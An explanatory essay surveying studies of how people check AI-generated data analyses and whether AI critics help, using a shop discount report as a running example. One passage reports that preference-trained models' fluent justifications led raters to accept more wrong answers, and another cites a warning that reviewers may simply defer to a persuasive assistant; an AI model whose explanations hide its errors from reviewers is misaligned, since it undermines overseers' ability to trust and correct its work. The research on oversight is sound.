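Of 174 analytic choices, 32 appeared in the human teams' models but in none of either agent's. The most substantial was the use of a measurement model, which combines several survey questions into an estimate of one underlying attitude and appeared in 24% of the human teams' models. The 32 also included the use of data from several Eastern European countries, including Hungary and Latvia, which appeared in 28% of human models. The agents' count of zero for these countries is probably a little too low, because the same data record at least three Eastern European countries in 4% of Codex's models and 9% of Claude Code's. Those models apparently used every available country without naming them. The instructions also asked for a focus on advanced welfare states, which may have led the agents to leave these countries out.

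Both agents also favoured some choices that humans seldom made. They adjusted for national income per person in every model, whereas the human teams did so in 8% of theirs. A multiverse built by these agents would include that adjustment in every analysis, so it would not show whether the conclusion depended on it.

The trading study had a similar gap. All 150 agents fitted a straight trend line, and none used the method based on relative changes that 58% of human teams had chosen in the earlier study on which the trading study was modelled. However, the instructions specified an average change per year, which favours a trend line.

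Gao and Xiao recommend combining the forks proposed by several models. This would have helped with paper I, where only one of the two models proposed the correction. But agents from two companies both left out the measurement models, so combining their lists would still have missed them. People who know the subject should therefore add to the list as well. For example, an AI analyst could run dozens of versions of the repeat-purchase rate without subtracting the cost of the discount, which the shop's accountant would probably ask about first.

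## What do human reviewers catch on their own?

The accountant would notice the missing cost from knowing the business, without reading any code. Other reviewers of the discount report might read its explanation, look through the tables, follow the code, recompute a value such as 72 out of 400, or check the result against what they know about the shop's customers.

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 professional analysts at a software company check AI-generated data analyses. This early observational study was meant to describe how people check an analysis, not to measure how well they do it. Each analyst had about 40 minutes to check one to four short analyses by Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that writes and runs code. They could see its explanation, code and intermediate tables. They had already done a practice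 task that contained an error, so they had reason to be alert.

In 41 of the 52 checks, the analyst first looked at what the AI had done, usually by reading its explanation or code. After noticing something odd, they often turned to the data. One analyst filtered the original table to confirm that a ranking of Nivea products had left out the brand "Nivea Men". Another checked whether a column of percentages added up to 100. Someone else questioned a list of films because "Jurassic World is not a Bollywood movie".

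Reviewers looked in different places, depending partly on their background. People used to handling large datasets tended to look at the tables, while a couple of software engineers started with the code. Some who did not know Python translated the steps into SQL, a language for querying databases. Others who could not follow the code were less sure of their verdicts.

The AI's own explanation can also mislead a reviewer. One task asked how many items bought in November were later returned, and the AI counted units instead of distinct products. An analyst used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, then approved the analysis because the result matched. Working out the expected answer before reading the explanation would have been a better test.

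Gu and colleagues don't report a detection rate, but their counts imply a minimum miss rate. Of the 52 checks, 39 were of flawed analyses. The analysts noticed a possible problem in 34 checks, at least 4 of which were of sound analyses. They therefore noticed nothing wrong in at least 9 of the 39 checks of flawed analyses (23%). They probably missed a larger share of the errors, because some of the problems they noticed may not have been the real ones.

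### How many flaws do people find?

Business users often see less than these analysts did. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave 10 marketing and sales professionals written explanations, without the code, of eight analyses of a fictional TV company's sales. They warned the participants that the AI often makes mistakes, asked them to list any shortcomings, and offered a bonus to the three who did best.

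Many of the flaws were spotted by only one person, and all 10 people missed some that could have led to a bad decision. Only five noticed an easy flaw, in which the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. In a later survey with new participants, 8 of 9 noticed it when the explanation set out each step separately.

The analyses came from Llama-3.1-70B, which is now an old model. Its age matters less than usual because the study tested the reviewers, not the model. A newer model would probably make fewer obvious mistakes, which could leave reviewers with the ones that are harder to catch.

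*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test. Thirty people whose jobs involve data analysis rated ten statements, four of them false, about visitors to an online shop on a scale from -3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate). Another 30 rated the same statements with the code and its output beside them.

| What people saw | Average for true statements | Average for false statements |
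|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Statements, code and output | 2.40 | 0.03 |

People who saw only the statements could not tell which were false. They rated the four false ones slightly higher, perhaps because those sounded more plausible. Seeing the code helped a lot, but people who saw it were still undecided, on average, about the false statements. One false statement said that the US had over 2,000 times as many sessions as Colombia, but the code gave 1,844. Another described visitors aged 45 to 70, but the code had no age filter. Just over half of the people who saw the code had little or no coding experience, so a group of programmers might have done better.

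### Knowing the business

A model critic could have caught some of the errors that the analysts caught in Gu and colleagues' study. For example, current models can recognize that Jurassic World is not a Bollywood film. People have a clearer advantage when the relevant facts are in neither the model's training data nor the artifacts.

Suppose the shop's files don't record account types, and each of the 12 accounts placed several tiny orders within a few minutes. A critic might reasonably take them for test accounts, while the shop's manager might recognise them as the staff of a café next door, who order separately to split the bill. The critic can still object that the report gives no evidence for the word "test", but only someone who knows the accounts can say whether the label is true. Someone who knows the shop is also needed to say what it meant by "work" and, if no file documents it,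 whether "purchases" includes replacement shipments.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the US, many of whom said they check AI output, for example against other online sources. Searching online won't settle questions like these, because no website lists the shop's test accounts.

Neither Gu and colleagues nor Virk and Liu measured this advantage, because their participants were checking unfamiliar data. People may well find more errors in their own company's figures, but they don't always use what they know. When the AI explained sudden peaks in TV sales without considering holidays, most of the marketing and sales professionals didn't notice. The shop would probably learn more by asking the manager "Were these 12 accounts test accounts?" than by asking whether the report looks right.

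### What people overlook

Virk and Liu's participants noticed explicit mistakes more often than missing steps. For example, nobody named a variable that the AI should have added to help predict sales. Both flaws in the discount report are omissions, since it lacks a confidence interval and a lookup of the accounts.

An AI critic may not make up for this weakness. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best AI system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by deleting passages.

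Reviewers also check positive results less closely. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, describes an experiment in which 210 journal reviewers each received one of two versions of a clinical trial report. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found fewer errors in the positive version and gave its methods higher scores, although the methods were identical. An analysis that concludes "the discount works" may therefore get an easier review than one that concludes "we found no clear effect".

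Seeing code that has run can falsely reassure reviewers. In Law and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the code rated the chatbot's overall reliability at 1.80 on the same kind of scale, and those who saw only the statements rated it at 1.37. The difference could be due to chance, but seeing the code did not make people wary of a chatbot that was wrong four times in ten. One person who saw the code said the facts "mostly matched the code outputs and calculations". Fluent writing may have a similar effect, but none of these studies varied how well the AI wrote.

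A lack of statistical training causes both false alarms and misses. One manager in Virk and Liu's study objected that the AI should have used more data to test its model than to train it, which is the reverse of normal practice. Someone who doesn't know how much chance can affect a trial of 800 people has no reason to doubt that a rise from 15% to 18% is real.

The evidence on time pressure is less direct. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, studied reports by stock analysts before and after the data company FactSet added an AI tool in December 2023. After the launch, reports that cited FactSet drew on 26% more sources, but the analysts' earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to their peers'. The decline was mostly among busy analysts, such as those who revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. A machine-learning model given the same information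 showed no decline, which suggests that the information was good enough but the analysts lacked the time to process it. Xue and colleagues inferred exposure to the tool from citations of FactSet and could not see who had used it.

### Planted errors in peer review

The largest tests of unaided human criticism come from medical journals. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. Each paper contained nine major planted errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. In an earlier BMJ experiment with eight planted errors, 221 reviewers found an average of two, and nobody found more than five.

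Individual reviewers varied widely in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on* reports a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, so finding only one error or as many as four would have been ordinary. If a team relies on one reviewer, the number of errors it catches therefore depends partly on chance.

These counts may understate what the reviewers saw, because a reviewer who finds fatal flaws may stop looking for others. Trisha Greenhalgh, an Oxford professor who reviewed the paper in the earlier experiment, recalls listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more, but the journal never asked her to. Stopping early can't explain all the misses, though. In Schroter and colleagues' study, the reviewers who did not reject the papers had not stopped reading because of a fatal flaw, yet they found fewer errors than the reviewers who rejected them. Fewer than 40%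 of the reviewers who did not reject the papers reported the most commonly detected error, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments.

Training reviewers helped only a little. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of evidence up to 2022, cites one trial in which trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Cochrane has little confidence in that result. According to ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes new approaches to scientific publishing, the benefit of training in the BMJ study was no longer apparent six months later.

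A recall of about 30% is a reasonable starting estimate for an expert who only reads a report. A reviewer at the shop could do better, because they can open the files, look up accounts and ask colleagues, and because the discount report is much shorter than a medical paper. But most shops don't employ anyone with a medical reviewer's training in research methods. The planted errors were also flaws in clinical trials, which may be easier or harder to spot than those in a business report. The published results don't include a false alarm rate, so we can't tell from them how likely a reviewer's objection is to be correct.

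### Human labels as a yardstick

Researchers who score critics often treat human verdicts as the correct answers. How far this is justified depends on how well the humans agree. The experts in AutoResearchEval reached a kappa of 0.85, but only after five rounds of refining their definitions.

The reviewers in Xue and colleagues' study had less preparation. The study used GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, to list the information sources, topics and analytical methods in stock analysts' reports. Two undergraduates each read 198 short segments (two more were unusable) and judged whether the model's list was completely right. These are the counts implied by the published totals.

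| | Student 2 passed it | Student 2 found fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 passed it | 145 | 12 | 157 |
| Student 1 found fault | 37 | 4 | 41 |
| Total | 182 | 16 | 198 |

The students agreed on 149 segments, or 75%. But both passed most segments, so they would agree about 75% of the time by chance, and kappa is only 0.03. If a critic had given Student 1's verdicts and been scored against Student 2's, its recall would be 25% (4 of 16) and its precision 10% (4 of 41). Those scores would make the critic look very poor, although neither student is known to be better than the other.

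Xue and colleagues report an accuracy of 73.23%, the share of segments that both students passed (145 segments). They call this conservative because one student's objection was enough to fail a segment. The measure is also strict because a single wrong or missing item counts against the whole segment. But an error that both students missed still counts as correct.

The small overlap between the students' objections makes it hard to know how many errors they both missed. Student 1 faulted only a quarter of the segments that Student 2 faulted. If the 41 segments Student 1 faulted were also a quarter of all the flawed segments, there would be 164 flawed segments in total. The real number is almost certainly much lower, because many of the students' objections were matters of opinion. For example, one student thought "COVID impact" was a topic about the whole economy, while the model had classed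 it as a topic about the company.

The 73.23% figure therefore measures only how often two students were satisfied with one model's lists. It doesn't mean that 27% of an AI analyst's judgements are unsupported, because nobody checked whether any conclusion followed from its evidence. Even if every verdict were right, sampling error with 198 segments would leave an interval from about 67% to 79%.

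Perfect agreement can also be weak evidence when the sample is small. In Yue and Qu's geometry study, human reviewers agreed with all 8 of the refutations they checked. Even if 31% of the critic's refutations were wrong, a random sample of 8 would contain no mistakes about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05).

### How much can one reviewer check?

A reviewer's recall depends on how many judgements they have time to check and how often they recognise a flaw when they check it:

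recall = share of judgements checked × share of flaws recognised when checked.

The longer report from the earlier example has 50 judgements, of which 10 are unsupported. If each judgement took 10 minutes to check, checking the whole report would take 500 minutes, or more than eight hours. Ten minutes is a guess, but a plausible one. Law and colleagues' participants took about 24 minutes to rate ten statements, including the questionnaires, and the analysts in Gu and colleagues' study averaged about 17 minutes per analysis.

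Few reviewers spend that long. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* describes a trial in which journal reviewers took a little under two hours per manuscript on average. In 110 minutes, the shop's reviewer could check 11 of the 50 judgements, or 22%. If the reviewer picked them at random, about two would be unsupported. A reviewer who recognised half of the flaws, as Virk and Liu's participants did with the price range, would find about one of the 10 unsupported judgements, a recall of 11%. At the same recognition rate, a full day's review would find about five.

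A reviewer with limited time could check more judgements by doing the quick ones first. If 20 of the judgements took 4 minutes each and the other 30 took 14, checking the whole report would still take 500 minutes. But in 110 minutes, the reviewer could check all 20 quick ones and two of the others, doubling the coverage to 44%.

Knowing where the flaws are likely to be would help reviewers even more. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) reports a test on artificial datasets in which 15% of the records contained errors. Reviewing a random 10% of the records would find 10% of the errors, but reviewing the 10% that automatic checks ranked most suspicious found 64%. Those checks looked for values that were impossible or inconsistent with others, so they would be less useful for finding an unsupported reason or conclusion.

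Some judgements also matter much more than others. The reviewer of the discount report should start with the 12 accounts, which are quick to look up and could change the result.

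## Do a model's critiques and explanations help human reviewers?

A reviewer with two hours to check 50 judgements could use a model's help in deciding where to look. In the discount report, the AI analyst's justification ("because they were test accounts") gives the reviewer a reason to accept the exclusion, while a critic's objection ("no step in the log reads the account type") gives a reason to doubt it. But a convincing justification can lead the reviewer to accept an unsupported judgement, and a convincing objection can lead them to reject a sound one.

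### Does a justification make errors easier to spot?

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) define error verifiability as how well a justification lets a reader tell whether an answer is right. They measure it by having raters judge answers with and without the justification.

| | Rater was right without the justification | Rater was wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
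| The answer is right | It should not put the rater off | It should persuade the rater to accept |
| The answer is wrong | It should not win the rater over | It should expose the error |

The score is the average of the rater's accuracy in the four situations once the justification is visible:

v = ¼ (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄).

Random guessing scores 0.5. A rater who accepts every answer also scores 0.5, even if the model is right 90% of the time, because that rater is right about all of the model's correct answers and wrong about all of its incorrect ones.

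Nineteen students judged answers to competition mathematics problems, and half of the answers were wrong. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. The difference is four judgements out of 152 of each kind, which could easily be due to chance, but a large benefit from seeing the justification is unlikely.

Three small models did the same task. The justification raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8% when they had to reply at once, but they reached 85.0% without it when they could reason first. A justification seems to help readers who can't or don't work through the problem themselves, and to add little for those who do.

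The other results come from using these models as raters, since their verdicts agreed moderately with the students' (kappa about 0.5). Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to have the lowest scores, mainly because raters accepted more of their wrong answers. Training a model towards responses that people prefer had a similar effect. On school mathematics, raters who saw one model's justifications caught 72% of the wrong answers they had missed without them, but this fell to 60% after the model was trained this way. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent writing hid the errors.

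That is plausible, but a stronger model gets only the harder questions wrong, and those errors may be hard to spot however the model explains them. Each set also had just 200 questions, so a model that is right 95% of the time leaves only 10 wrong answers to score.

They then had models rewrite the justifications without changing the answers. The table shows the range of score changes across three models and two sets of questions of each type.

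| Change to the justification | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps, formal wording or simpler wording | -0.080 to +0.030 | -0.014 to +0.043 |
| Comparison with the model's other attempts, with disagreements pointed out | +0.024 to +0.083 | -0.069 to +0.036 |
| Fact check of each claim by a stronger model | Not tested | +0.026 to +0.086 |

Making the justifications sound less certain when the model's confidence was low also did little, usually improving the score by less than 0.02. Only two changes helped consistently, each on one type of question. Both gave raters information that the original justification lacked. The fact checks are in effect a critic's objections written into the justification.

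This measure depends on whether an answer is right, not whether it is supported. A justification that persuaded the reviewer to accept "the discount works" would therefore score well if the discount does work, even if the analysis didn't support that claim.

### Early experiments with critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarise texts and to criticise summaries. In one example, the critique corrected a summary that had placed a story in a medieval kingdom when it was set in a video game.

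In one study, reviewers listed the flaws in three kinds of summary: those written by a model, those written honestly by a person, and those in which a person had deliberately hidden a flaw. For each kind, some reviewers worked alone and others saw up to eight critiques by the model. Reviewers who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws. They found the deliberately hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for reviewers who worked alone.

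The extra objections were about as reliable as the others. The people who had hidden the flaws judged 71% of the objections valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they didn't. But reviewers raised more objections with help, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. The setup probably favoured the critic, since the researchers chose long texts to get a larger effect and told reviewers to read only as much as they needed.

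For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into short programs written by ChatGPT, and to check that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, on contractors' ratings of critiques of such programs. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

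To see what a person adds, the researchers pre-filled the review form with CriticGPT's comments and let contractors edit it. This comparison used naturally occurring bugs that a person had already caught once.

| Reviewer | Thoroughness | Invented bugs and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | High | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT | In between |

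The contractors contributed mainly by deleting bad comments. They seldom added their own, so a bug that CriticGPT missed was likely to go unreported.

The same would probably happen in the earlier shop example, where the critic made 18 objections to a report with 50 judgements, and 8 of the objections were right. Suppose the reviewer checks all 18, upholds 7 of the right ones and wrongly upholds 2 of the others. Precision rises from 44% to 78% (7 of 9), while recall falls from 80% to 70%. The two unsupported judgements that the critic missed stay in the report unless the reviewer also checks judgements without objections.

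McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of this difference must come from selection, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. The critiques could also have persuaded people of problems that weren't real, since nobody had planted these errors and there was no answer key.

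These models are all old, and newer critics find more. The experiments are still useful because they compare people, critics and teams on the same work. None of the tests described so far has done this for critics of data analyses.

### When reviewers defer to the critic

A reviewer who agrees with a model's objection may have checked it or may simply trust the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the assistant. A reviewer who did so would add no independent check, even though the review would appear to include one.

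*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI fact-checker helped people judge the accuracy of sentences from AI responses. People worked either alone or with one of nine kinds of help. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It was right on only about 60% of them, so people had good reason not to rely on it.

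| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict made people most accurate when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Seeing only the quotes helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Seeing two complete arguments for opposite verdicts neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because people ignored them.

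On easier sentences, where the fact-checker was nearly always right, deferring to it would have done much less harm. Whether to show a critic's verdict therefore depends on how often the critic is right about that kind of judgement. Most of the shop's critic's objections are wrong (its precision is 44%), so the reviewer should see its evidence before its verdict.

Jain and colleagues also let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and gave people the rest. This arrangement was right 89.3% of the time when people worked without help and 91.3% when they saw the quotes, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. However, the people who saw the quotes may have had more practice. In a later round, the same arrangement reached 90.3% when people worked without help.

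By then, people's unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotes no longer made a detectable difference, and people were less accurate with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence than without any help. As with the mathematics students, help did little for people who could already do the task well. Reviewers with different expertise, such as an accountant and a statistician, might therefore need different help with the same report.

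### Objections that a reviewer can check

Quotes worked because people could read them and decide for themselves. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle by requiring every critique to include a witness, meaning evidence of the error that a reviewer can check from a small part of the work. The reviewer, who has limited time and effort, marks the critique as upheld, rejected or unresolved.

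For the discount report, the comment "p is 0.25, run this line" is a witness if the critic supplies the line. In Python, the line could be `proportions_ztest([72, 60], [400, 400])`, where the first list gives the number of buyers in each group and the second gives the number of customers. "The conclusion seems strong" is not a witness, because the reviewer would have to redo the critic's thinking to assess it.

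Marro and colleagues distinguish three kinds of critique, and the discount report could attract all of them.

| Kind of critique | Objection to the discount report | Witness |
|---|---|---|
| The answer contains an error | "Works" does not follow from the two rates | The line of code and its result, 0.25 |
| The question is flawed | "Work" has more than one meaning | Two definitions that give different answers for this trial |
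| The answer leaves out something needed to check it | The report does not show that the 12 accounts were test accounts | A search of the log for the account-type field, with no results |

The third kind lets a critic call a judgement unsupported without calling it false.

A witness also saves the reviewer time. If each of the shop critic's 18 objections took two minutes to check, the reviewer would finish in 36 minutes, compared with more than eight hours for checking every judgement from scratch. An upheld witness shows that something is wrong, but there may still be errors where the critic found nothing it could demonstrate.

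Marro and colleagues tried the method on mathematics. Eight models wrote 352 questions, answered each other's questions and criticised the answers. Other models voted on disputed critiques, and people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science decided when the vote was not unanimous. The ranking of the eight models hardly changed when the researchers replaced these people with a single model, even when that model was GPT-3.5, by far the worst of the eight at answering the questions. This suggests that reviewers can check a specific objection to work they could not have done themselves.

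This evidence is indirect, because a ranking can stay the same while some individual verdicts change. The researchers also did not compare critiques with and without witnesses. And the method assumes that the reviewer never upholds an invalid witness, which is a hard standard for a shop manager to meet. The manager can run the line and see 0.25 without trusting the critic's arithmetic, but can't tell whether the critic chose the right test, and so still has to trust some of its statistics.

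Nor can a witness settle a fork, such as whether the shop should count purchases within 30 days or 90.

### Splitting the analysis into steps

A tool can present the analysis in a form that is easier to check, instead of adding objections. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of a data analysis tool. One was an ordinary chat. Another showed one step at a time, with its assumptions and code, and let the user edit both before continuing. The third listed all the assumptions, then the plan, then the code, and let the user edit every part. In the discount trial, "these 12 accounts are test accounts" could appear as an assumption, and the manager could correct it before the code ran.

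Eighteen people each did six tasks, two with each of the three versions. The AI always made mistakes unless the user stepped in. In 31 of the 108 attempts, the person said the task was finished when a mistake remained: 13 times with the chat, 10 with the version that listed everything first and 8 with the step-by-step version. These differences were not statistically significant, but with only 36 attempts per version, the study could easily have missed a real improvement.

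Participants said both new versions made checking easier and gave them more control. One participant, who otherwise tended to "just go with it", became more critical of assumptions when they were editable. But changing an early step made the tool regenerate everything after it and discard later edits, so some people avoided making changes.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, found a clearer benefit with school mathematics. Their 125 participants looked for planted errors in worked solutions. Those who read plain text detected 73.5% of the errors, while those who used interactive formats detected 80.6% to 85.6% and were slightly faster. The best format drew the solution as a diagram of linked steps. This seems to conflict with the finding that numbered steps don't make justifications easier to check,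 but the raters in that test were models. Unlike models, people can lose their place in a dense paragraph, so they benefit from highlighted numbers and a summary of the problem beside each step. *ExCritique* (2026) also reports that people found more problematic AI explanations with an interactive visual tool than with a baseline.

Showing reviewers more information does not always help them. Separating the explanation into steps helped Virk and Liu's business users notice that the AI had tested only one price. With steps alone, 8 of 9 noticed, but only 4 of 9 did when the explanation also listed two alternatives for each step. On half of the tasks, however, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. With nine people per version, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

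### Warnings during an analysis

*MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a critic monitors a data science agent as it works and attaches warnings to suspicious steps. The study compared three groups of five people. One group saw the agent's raw logs, the second saw summaries with warnings, and the third used the full system, which also suggested repairs and offered to run checks.

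People with raw logs succeeded in 5 of 10 tasks, and each of the other two groups succeeded in 9 of 10. All seven failures were attempts that had used up the 30-minute limit, so the difference may reflect how quickly people could get the agent to finish more than how well they caught errors.

The warnings give more direct evidence. The same detection method produced 39 warnings in the second group and 36 in the third, but people fixed an average of 0.8 in the second group and 2.8 in the third. If those are averages per person, the totals are about 4 of 39 and 14 of 36. An objection is therefore much more likely to change the analysis when the tool makes it easy to act on. But nobody measured how many warnings were correct, so some fixes may have been unnecessary.

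MUSE users also trusted the results significantly more than the second group did, although both groups succeeded equally often. That extra trust could be justified if their checks gave them better evidence, but they may have trusted the results because the system had checked them. The survey in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) has a similar limitation. Across 5,834 responses, people involved in an AI conference preferred AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy, but those preferences don't show which reviews found more real errors. The AI reviewer also had trouble judging which problems mattered most, which a human reviewer with little time needs to know.

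The kind of warning mattered too. More than half of the agent's mistakes were unchecked assumptions about what the data meant, but warnings about the data's meaning led to only two revisions and one question. Warnings about testing a model on a single split of the data, a problem with a standard fix, led to seven revisions. A warning about the 12 accounts would concern the data's meaning, so a critic would probably do better to ask the shop's manager about them directly.
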